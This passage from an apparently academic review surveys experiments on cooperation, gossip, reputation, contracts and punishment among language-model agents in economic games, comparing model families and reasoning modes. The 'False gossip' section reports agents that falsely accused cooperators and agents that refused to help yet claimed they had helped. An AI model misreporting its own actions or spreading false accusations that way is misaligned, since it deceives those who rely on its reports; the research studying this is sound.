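Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, put similar questions to two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a public goods game with three players. Refusing to contribute is a blunter sanction in this game than in a two-player one because it also harms any other player who contributed, whereas paid punishment can target only the free-rider. With a multiplier of 2, a player who withholds one unit gains a third of a unit and reduces each of the others' payoffs by two thirds of a unit.

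Wei and colleagues' mathematical analysis nevertheless found that the most robust cooperative rules require a player in good standing to contribute when both others are good and hold back when exactly one is bad, because tolerating even one free-rider lets free-riding spread. By default, both models' verdicts resembled image scoring. When told that refusing to contribute can be acceptable and that the aim was to resist free-riders, the models approved of holding back more often, mainly when both other players were bad. When exactly one was bad, they approved in only a minority of runs.

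This seems to conflict with the drift towards simple standing that Pires and colleagues found. But Wei and colleagues used a different game and called the two actions X and Y, so the different results don't necessarily mean that the models have changed.

### What happens when agents can gossip

A model loses nothing by judging donors in a questionnaire, but the agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* are instructed to maximise their own long-term rewards and have to act on what they hear. Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient then sends everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Each agent keeps a log of these messages and a memory of its own encounters.

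The agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner again. Helping takes 1 unit from the giver and gives the receiver 5, so an agent that helps now and receives help in the next round gains if it values a unit next round at more than a fifth of a unit now. The experimenters set this relative value, the discount factor, at 0.99. Gossip makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because it is also a stable outcome for every agent to refuse to help.

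The table shows how often donors helped in the version with no fixed end, averaged over five runs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the labels in the second column come from the paper.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |
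| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Cooperation rose with all eight models. The three with the lowest cooperation rates under gossip also varied most between runs. Although the agents expected the game to continue indefinitely, each made only four decisions as a donor, judging by the scores, so the results cannot show whether cooperation would last for a hundred rounds.

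*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* concludes that reasoning models respond more to incentives than chat models do, rather than being less cooperative. The evidence for this stronger response is better than the evidence for a general difference in cooperation. With gossip, the chat models helped 87% of the time on average and the reasoning models 85%. When the game had a known end, so that no purely self-interested agent should help, the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, while some chat models went on helping. Lowering the weight on future rewards also reduced cooperation, most clearly among the reasoning models.

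The division into reasoning and non-reasoning models is doubtful, however. The paper counts Qwen3-235B-Instruct as a reasoning model, but a later benchmark, CoopEval, classes a smaller Instruct model from the same family as non-reasoning. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1 with its reasoning mode on and off, and with gossip the two differed by only 6 percentage points.

In one test, the experimenters replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, and cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told agents which digit meant approval. Even then, several models cooperated less than with full messages. A sentence of criticism conveys a judgement about what donors should do as well as what one donor did. Agents running on the reasoning models mostly criticised donors who refused, while those on chat models tended to comment neutrally.

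When the experimenters added an agent that never helped, the others also helped it less and less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. Paid punishment is supposed to have the same effect, but here each refusal saved the donor a unit.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes the experiment as a test of whether gossip can coordinate agents that are already capable, and contrasts it with its own attempt to have untrained programs discover reputation from payoffs alone. The language models in the experiment had already been trained on a great deal of text about gossip and reputation.

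### False gossip

An agent can falsely accuse a cooperator without giving up any of its own payoff, which it would have to do to punish one. If other agents believe the accusation, the victim loses help from all of them.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested this with two colluding agents that praised each other, accused everyone else and never helped. On most models the colluders still earned less than the ordinary agents, who compared the messages with their own experience, discounted the invented criticism and helped the colluders less. In another version donors could lie about their own behaviour. Agents on the strongest reasoning models mostly stayed honest and cooperative, while those on weaker models sometimes refused to help but claimed they had, and ended up earning less.

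In a preliminary experiment in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the cooperation level fell by about a third, from 0.726 when agents reported truthfully to 0.47 when they could manipulate what they passed on. The ten agents were programs that learn a donation game by trial and error, not language models.

The two results may differ because language models are better at checking a rumour against what they remember. But the first experiment added only two liars to a group of ordinary agents, whereas in the second anyone could lie. Language models would face a harder test in a group where most agents gain by lying.

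### Records, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (2026), the benchmark in which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found that recent models defect in one-off games, compares several remedies on the same models. These are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, each under the following arrangements:

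- Repetition: the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Reputation: partners change every round, and each player sees what its current partner did in up to three earlier rounds. A fuller version adds what that partner's own partners had done.
- Mediation: players may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. It can cooperate for everyone if all of them delegate and defect if someone does not.
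- Contracts: players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The agents drafted the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

A contract can deter defection as a fine does, but without destroying any points. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must give its partner 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of none, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Nobody has to volunteer to punish, which removes the second-order problem. But the players must have something to transfer, and something outside the game must enforce the transfer.

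In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's actions only | 0.32 | not tested |
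| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection increased cooperation under every arrangement where it could be simulated, but reduced it when no arrangement was in place. Under contracts or mediation, the models that cooperated poorly, especially GPT-4o, also earned less and became rarer. Tewolde and colleagues could not simulate selection under reputation because partners changed every round, so payoffs were not tied to fixed match-ups.

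Reputation did worst, although in theory the fuller version can sustain cooperation as well as the others. One reason seems to be that agents on most of the models free-rode at least half the time in the first round of the public goods game, so many players immediately acquired a poor record. After that, agents defected against known defectors in 80% to 100% of cases, as a sanction requires. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a player gained little from a good reputation.

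More information made the results slightly worse in CoopEval, whereas a longer trace had helped the Claude agents in the donor game. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly. Gossip may have worked better because agents received a verdict instead of a record to interpret, but CoopEval mixed different models and used other games, so comparing the two sets of results can't show whether that was the reason.

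### Compared with paid punishment

CoopEval's arrangements do not include costly punishment, and the agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* could refuse to help others but could not pay to reduce anyone's earnings. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) studied both gossip and paid punishment with GPT-4o agents, but in separate games.

In the punishment game, an agent sees a player keep $10 instead of sharing it, and can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. 64.8% of agents punished when their next partner would learn of the choice, compared with 48.9% when the choice stayed private. Some of the punishment therefore comes from a wish to look trustworthy, though nearly half of the agents punished even without that incentive.

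The punishers' better reputation also failed to earn back what they spent on punishing. In the next stage, partners entrusted about 50% of their money to punishers and 41% to the others, and the experimenters tripled it. Punishers also returned more, 55% against 45%. Assuming partners again had $10, both groups kept about $6.75, but the punishers had already spent $2. Even if a punisher had returned only 45%, the extra trust would have brought in about $1.50, less than the $2 spent. With several later partners, the same reputation might have earned back the $2.

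In the other game, groups of four played a public goods game with new partners each round. Contributions rose when agents could send notes about a player to that player's next partners. In another version, the group could also vote to exclude someone for a round, also without a fee. The vote raised contributions further only after Cross and colleagues added a prompt about the best long-term strategy.

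Gossip may also make paid punishment work better by helping players identify whom to punish. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained reinforcement learners to gather apples that stop regrowing wherever the agents pick them all. An agent could fire a beam that removed another from play for a while, but this took time it could have spent gathering. Each agent first formed opinions of the others from its own observations, and the experimenters varied how much the agents shared these opinions.

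When opinions reached the whole population, agents aimed the beam more consistently at those with bad reputations, and the apples lasted longer. Average harvests were more than twice those of agents without reputations. Part of that gain came from the design, which rewarded each agent directly for having a good reputation. The experiment also assumes that everyone reports honestly. Harvests were also less equal, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover.

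## Why do some model families sustain cooperation while others let it collapse?

Experiments suggest several causes, and their effects depend on the game. In a game played only once, making GPT-4o reason before it answers turns it from a reliable contributor into a frequent free-rider. Yet models trained to reason have managed a shared resource better than other models of similar size. Models from different developers also differ, but models from the same developer can differ just as much.

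Two models from different companies usually differ in their data, size and training, so any of these could explain a gap in cooperation between them. Changing one thing about a single model gives stronger evidence about what affects cooperation.

### Does reasoning make a model free-ride?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, changed only how GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached its decision in a one-round public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and contributes all or none of them. The program doubles the pot and splits it equally among the four, so a player who contributes ends up with 50 points fewer than if it had kept them, whatever the others do.

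GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once. When Li and Shirado required it to write out five or six reasoning steps before choosing, contributions fell by about 60%. Adding more steps did not restore them, and with 15 steps GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials. In another version, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. This reduced contributions by 57.7%.

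Because the model was still GPT-4o, differences in training cannot explain the fall. Qwen3-8B also stopped cooperating almost entirely when told to reason step by step in Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma. It is less clear which part of the reasoning mattered. In one five-step example, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through both choices, compared them, and finished with a step about uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, an aim the prompt had not set. An instruction to reflect may also imply that the first answer was wrong. Researchers could test these possibilities by asking for the same number of steps about the group's total earnings, or by asking GPT-4o to answer again without telling it to reflect.

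Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025. They ran six games 100 times with each model, including two in which an agent could pay 6 points to remove 30 from another player. In one, the target had kept its points after the agent shared, and in the other, it had taken points from somebody else. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated or punished, first without and then with reasoning.

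| Models compared | Contributed, public goods game | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Punished own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | fell | rose |

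Cooperation fell in every pair, and all four reasoning versions gave away less when they could share 100 points with a partner. All four also became less likely to punish a partner who had exploited them, but only the OpenAI and Google models became less likely to punish on another player's behalf. Reasoning therefore does not make models generally unwilling to use costly punishment.

The Claude comparison is the cleanest, because it uses one model with its reasoning mode on and off, and it shows by far the smallest effect in the public goods game. The other pairs are separately released models. Li and Shirado assume that each pair shares training data and algorithms because the release dates are close, but GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart and may differ in more than reasoning. Still, prompting alone lowered GPT-4o's cooperation to 33%, not far above o1's 20%, so reasoning could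 account for much of that gap. Reasoning cannot explain DeepSeek-V3's behavior, because that model hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

### What happens when reasoning models join a group?

Li and Shirado then formed groups of four from every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. The groups played ten rounds of the same public goods game, 100 times for each mix. The agents saw what others had chosen but did not know how many rounds remained.

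Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 agents earned 740. These figures appear to be a group's total gain over what it would have had if nobody contributed. Each contribution adds 100 points to that total, and the four players have 40 chances to contribute between them, so the maximum gain is 4,000. On that reading, GPT-4o agents contributed about 98% of the time and o1 agents about 19%.

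In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, the GPT-4o agents initially contributed 95% of the time and the o1 agents 20%, for an average of 57.5%. All four shared the pot equally, so an o1 agent earned about 75 points more than a GPT-4o agent in the first round. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less and the o1 agents more, until the two models behaved similarly and the group's contribution rate settled below 50%.

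The decline shows that GPT-4o agents respond to free-riding, but it does not show that they respond to reasoning, because a programmed player that contributed a fifth of the time might have had the same effect. o1's free-riding also depended on circumstances. It contributed more when others did and when it started with more points.

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study in which people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute, though researchers still dispute what that finding means. For language models, Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback encourages giving, while reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from earlier work on programs that play poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They did not test this explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that contributing in a single round always leaves the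 contributor 50 points worse off, and a model that works through the payoffs is more likely to identify this loss.

### Does the effect hold in repeated games and newer models?

The effect is much smaller in Affonso's 2026 benchmark, where most cooperation games last ten rounds. It includes three pairs of standard and reasoning models:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3% with it.
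- Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it.
- DeepSeek-V3 cooperated 31.0% of the time, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 36.6%.

Reasoning mode raised all three pairs' scores in other games that require thinking several moves ahead, so its small effect on cooperation does not mean that it did nothing.

DeepSeek-R1's higher cooperation rate also seems to reflect forgiveness more than stronger reciprocity. R1 cooperated 50.7% of the time after an opponent cooperated, slightly less than V3. After an opponent defected, it still cooperated 22.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for V3. This gives free-riders less reason to stop defecting.

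Other repeated games show a similarly mixed pattern. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues claim in their title that reasoning models become free-riders. This fits o1-mini and o1-preview, but o3-mini at its medium setting always gave more than 5 tokens. When gossip was allowed, DeepSeek-V3.1 helped about as often with reasoning as without it. In single-round games, Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected with or without reasoning. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 may therefore have been large because models that answered directly still contributed by default at the time.

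### When reasoning helps a group

Careful calculation can favour restraint in a game where overuse soon hurts everyone. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation called GovSim to study common-pool games. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, fishing ends for good. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean water but keep the same mathematics.

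Together, the agents can take 50 tons a month without reducing the stock. If each takes 10 tons a month, each collects 120 tons over the 12 months. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets an average of 20 tons and nothing afterwards. Even an agent that cares only about its own catch therefore has a strong reason to keep fish in the lake, although it would prefer that the others do most of the holding back.

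Many models still failed. In the table, a run succeeds if the resource lasts all 12 months. Each model had 15 runs, five in each version of the game.

| Model | Successful runs | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.1 |
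| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 |

All of these models predate the reasoning models of late 2024. The gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku is almost as large as any gap between developers, so a developer's general approach to training alone cannot explain the results.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to foresee the effects of overuse. They gave each model four sets of 150 short problems about the simulation. Models that more often chose a sustainable catch when acting alone also kept their groups going longer, and this skill accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. But the models' scores on the other three tests also correlated closely with survival. More capable models tend to do better at everything, so these correlations cannot show that foresight caused groups to survive longer.

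An experiment that changed the prompt gives stronger evidence. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence telling each agent that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups survived four months longer on average. The sentence was meant to prompt universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to calculate. To separate these two effects, researchers could give some agents only the limit and ask others only to imagine everyone acting alike.

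*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) repeated much of the original study and tested several such prompts. Stating limits explicitly helped the older models substantially, while newer models were better at handling limits that the prompt only implied. This fits the view that the older models failed more because they didn't work out the limits than because they weren't inclined to cooperate.

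Van Erven and colleagues also added DeepSeek-R1, one of its smaller distilled versions and Phi-4, which they class as reasoning-oriented models. In their setting, reasoning-oriented models outperformed general-purpose models of similar scale. In Gupta and colleagues' fishing villages, groups running on DeepSeek-R1 also lasted longest when fish were plentiful. But DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's single-round public goods game.

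These results are compatible if reasoning makes an agent respond more to what a game rewards. In a single round, free-riding always earns an agent more than contributing. When agents fish a lake for a year, taking everything at once earns them much less than restraint. But the comparisons differ in more than the number of rounds. For example, GovSim agents can also talk. A better test would have one model play single-round and repeated versions of the same public goods game, with its reasoning on and off in each.

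When Piatti and colleagues removed discussions from GovSim groups running the four most successful models, agents overused the resource by 22% more. In their discussions, agents mostly negotiated and shared information, and only about 1% of messages excused behaviour or threatened consequences for it.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025) mixed DeepSeek-V3, one of the best models at the fishing game, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. They found that a strong model could lead a weaker one to behave more sustainably. By contrast, o1 had lowered GPT-4o's contributions. An agent that overfishes because it has miscalculated can learn the limit from another agent, but knowing the limit doesn't help when an agent free-rides because doing so raises its payoff.

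Even successful groups were vulnerable to deliberate selfishness. When Piatti and colleagues added a profit-seeking newcomer to four GPT-4o agents after three months, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others discussed the limit with it.

### How much depends on the developer?

Among the models from seven developers in Affonso's benchmark, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores in games of coordination and competition were much closer together. A general lack of skill at games therefore probably doesn't explain why some models cooperated so little.

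Affonso names the developer as the best predictor of cooperation, but supports this only with averages, not a formal test. In a calculation from the published rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average.

The study's design matters almost as much. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another as well as programmed opponents. The nine most capable (frontier) models played only the programmed opponents, once per pairing. Splitting the models into these two sets accounts for 36% of the variation, compared with about 4% for a random split. The sets differ in both capability and opponents, so the benchmark cannot separate the effects of the two.

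The gap within the Claude family shows how much this could matter. Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 39.8%, but Opus's opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds that preceded its decisions and Haiku's in only 50%. Both models mostly returned what they received:

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
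| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |

Based on these figures, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first if its opponents had cooperated only as often as Haiku's did, compared with 37% for Haiku. The gap would shrink from 32 points to 12. This adjustment may be too large, because some programmed opponents copy the model's moves, so a more cooperative model causes some of its opponents' cooperation.

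Comparing models within each set is a fairer way to compare developers. Among the nine frontier models, all four Claude models cooperated more than all five from OpenAI and Google, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the nine results were independent. Among the sixteen cheaper models, however, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash all cooperated more than Claude Haiku 4.5. The evidence supports a difference between Claude and the other frontier models tested, but not a general ranking of developers.

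### What changes from one generation to the next?

Affonso's figure for the decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models, from 50.3% to 1.5%, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. Within the Mini class, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%, and within the Nano class it fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. These models faced the same opponents, so the decline is real within this benchmark. Even after an opponent cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time. By these figures, upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would not quite double defection, from about 50% to 94%, whereas Affonso warns of a 33-fold increase.

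Google's Flash models moved in the opposite direction, from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. Most of the rise reflects stronger reciprocity. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 12.5% of the time after an opponent cooperated, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 83.6% of the time. Both almost always defected after an opponent defected.

Neither trend holds consistently in the developers' larger models. Against the programmed opponents, cooperation fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rose from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. A lasting difference between companies cannot explain changes this large between consecutive versions. The benchmark does not show whether they came from differences in the data, the training or the amount of reasoning.

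### Do models still cooperate in the last round?

Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play, so they knew that cooperating in the last round could not bring a later reward. Among people, cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma usually falls to between 10% and 20%.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
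| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round 9 but behaved very differently afterward. Affonso suggests that most frontier Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperates only while it can still benefit later.

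Affonso also acknowledges that Claude models may not apply end-of-game reasoning to cooperation. A rule of copying the opponent's last move would produce similar figures. Opus 4.6 came close to following that rule, and its cooperation rate barely changed between rounds 9 and 10. Sonnet 4.5's rate fell, so last-round cooperation is not a fixed trait of the Claude family.

Telling the models that only their own earnings matter could help distinguish between these explanations. Huynh and colleagues did this in their collective-risk game, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped contributing when there was no risk to avert. If Opus 4.6 also defected in the last round with this instruction, its usual cooperation would look more like a default for prompts that don't specify a goal. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale.

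### Size, tuning and the prompt

The remaining candidates have weaker or narrower support. The table sets out what would isolate each one and the nearest evidence so far.

| Possible cause | What would isolate it | Nearest evidence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Models of several sizes with the same data and training | Teo's largest Qwen 2.5 models settled about 2 tokens below the smallest | Covers one family |
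| Instruction tuning | One model before and after tuning | Teo's tuned models opened about 5 tokens higher than untuned ones | Covers one family, without punishment |
| Generous opening | First-generation strategies set by the experimenter | Claude's successful donor-game runs began slightly more generously than its failures | Chance, with only five runs |
| Bias in new strategies | Inheritance from randomly chosen agents | Newcomers in the best Claude run often gave more than the agents they learned from | Selection, or a response to the stated goal |
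| Response to one prompt | Many wordings tried on every model | Huynh and colleagues' reworded prompts | Covers one game and few wordings |

Model size has no consistent effect on cooperation. Larger Qwen 2.5 models contributed slightly less, while only large models sustained the shared resources in GovSim. The games make different demands, since contributing tokens requires no calculation, but a group that cannot work out a sustainable catch will probably overfish. Models from different developers also differ in training data and methods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

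Instruction tuning is the only cause in the table for which a study compared models before and after the training. But it cannot by itself explain why one company's models cooperate more than another's, because nearly all the models in these comparisons are instruction-tuned.

Huynh and colleagues show that small changes to a prompt can greatly change how cooperative a model appears. When the prompt hinted twice that players might split the cost equally, Qwen3-235B agents contributed 18.4 units each on average, the least of the five models, and almost always missed the target. Without the two hints, they contributed 34.7 units, the second most, and reached the target, but they earned less than before because they contributed far more than it required. A different rewording reduced Grok 4.20's contributions from 35.1 units to 20.6.

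The other three models hardly changed under these rewordings, so models also differ in how sensitive they are to wording. Huynh and colleagues hypothesize that an equal split may be an obvious solution that models work out for themselves, or that later stages of training encourage them to contribute their share unless told otherwise.

### Could training methods explain the differences?

Affonso suggests that Claude's cooperation comes from constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic in which a model learns from feedback based on a written set of principles. As evidence, Affonso reports that the Claude models' written explanations closely resembled one another and mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as those from other developers' models. The explanations from OpenAI's models did not resemble one another as closely.

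The comparison mainly measures which words the models use, so it is good evidence of a shared writing style but weaker evidence about cooperation. Haiku 4.5 shares the style but cooperated less than several models without it. Affonso also notes that these data cannot identify the cause, since nobody varied the training method.

Researchers could isolate the effect of training by taking one partly trained model, finishing its training in two ways and testing both versions in the same games. They would need to measure punishment as well as contributions, since a model trained to be agreeable might give generously but refuse to punish anyone. Li and Shirado cite earlier studies in which further training or prompts with explicit social incentives made models more prosocial. Those results suggest that training can change cooperation, but they don't show which difference in training makes Claude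 behave differently from GPT or Gemini.

### Does one model's behaviour describe its family?

An explanation can hold for one model in one game without holding for that model elsewhere, let alone for its developer's other models. Several models have been both cooperative and uncooperative in the experiments described so far:

| Model | More cooperative result | Less cooperative result |
|---|---|---|
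| GPT-4o | Contributed in 96% of single-round public goods games | Gave about 20% at most in the donor game |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gave 14.34 of 20 tokens in SanctSim | Contributed in 23% of single-round public goods games |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Ran the longest-lived fishing villages when fish were plentiful | Never contributed in single-round public goods games |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Gave 18.71 of 20 tokens in SanctSim | Cooperated 19.9% of the time in Affonso's benchmark |

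Llama's two results may both reflect the behaviour of the agents it played with. In Affonso's games, it cooperated more often after an opponent defected (22.2%) than after an opponent cooperated (14.3%), which rewards defection. In SanctSim, Llama agents met no free-riders, so any weakness in dealing with them would not have shown.

Li and Shirado found that prompting GPT-4o to reason at length made it free-ride more in a single-round game. This does not explain why GPT-4o agents gave so little in the donor game, where they did not have to reason at length before each gift. One plausible reason is that the donor game prompt gave them the goal of finishing with as many units as possible. Running the game without that goal would test this.

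The evidence for cooperation across the Claude family comes from more models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the donor game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in single-round games and four frontier models in Affonso's benchmark. But Claude 3 Haiku used up GovSim's resources in the first month of every run, and two of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations never became much more generous. Huynh and colleagues tested only one model from each developer, so their results don't show whether Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior is specific to that model or shared by other Claude models.

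A test of whole families would need several models from each developer, of different sizes and generations. All of them would have to face the same opponents under the same prompts, only some of which state the goal. Affonso's collection of games could be used for this if the frontier models also played one another, with enough repetitions to measure how much each model varies between runs.
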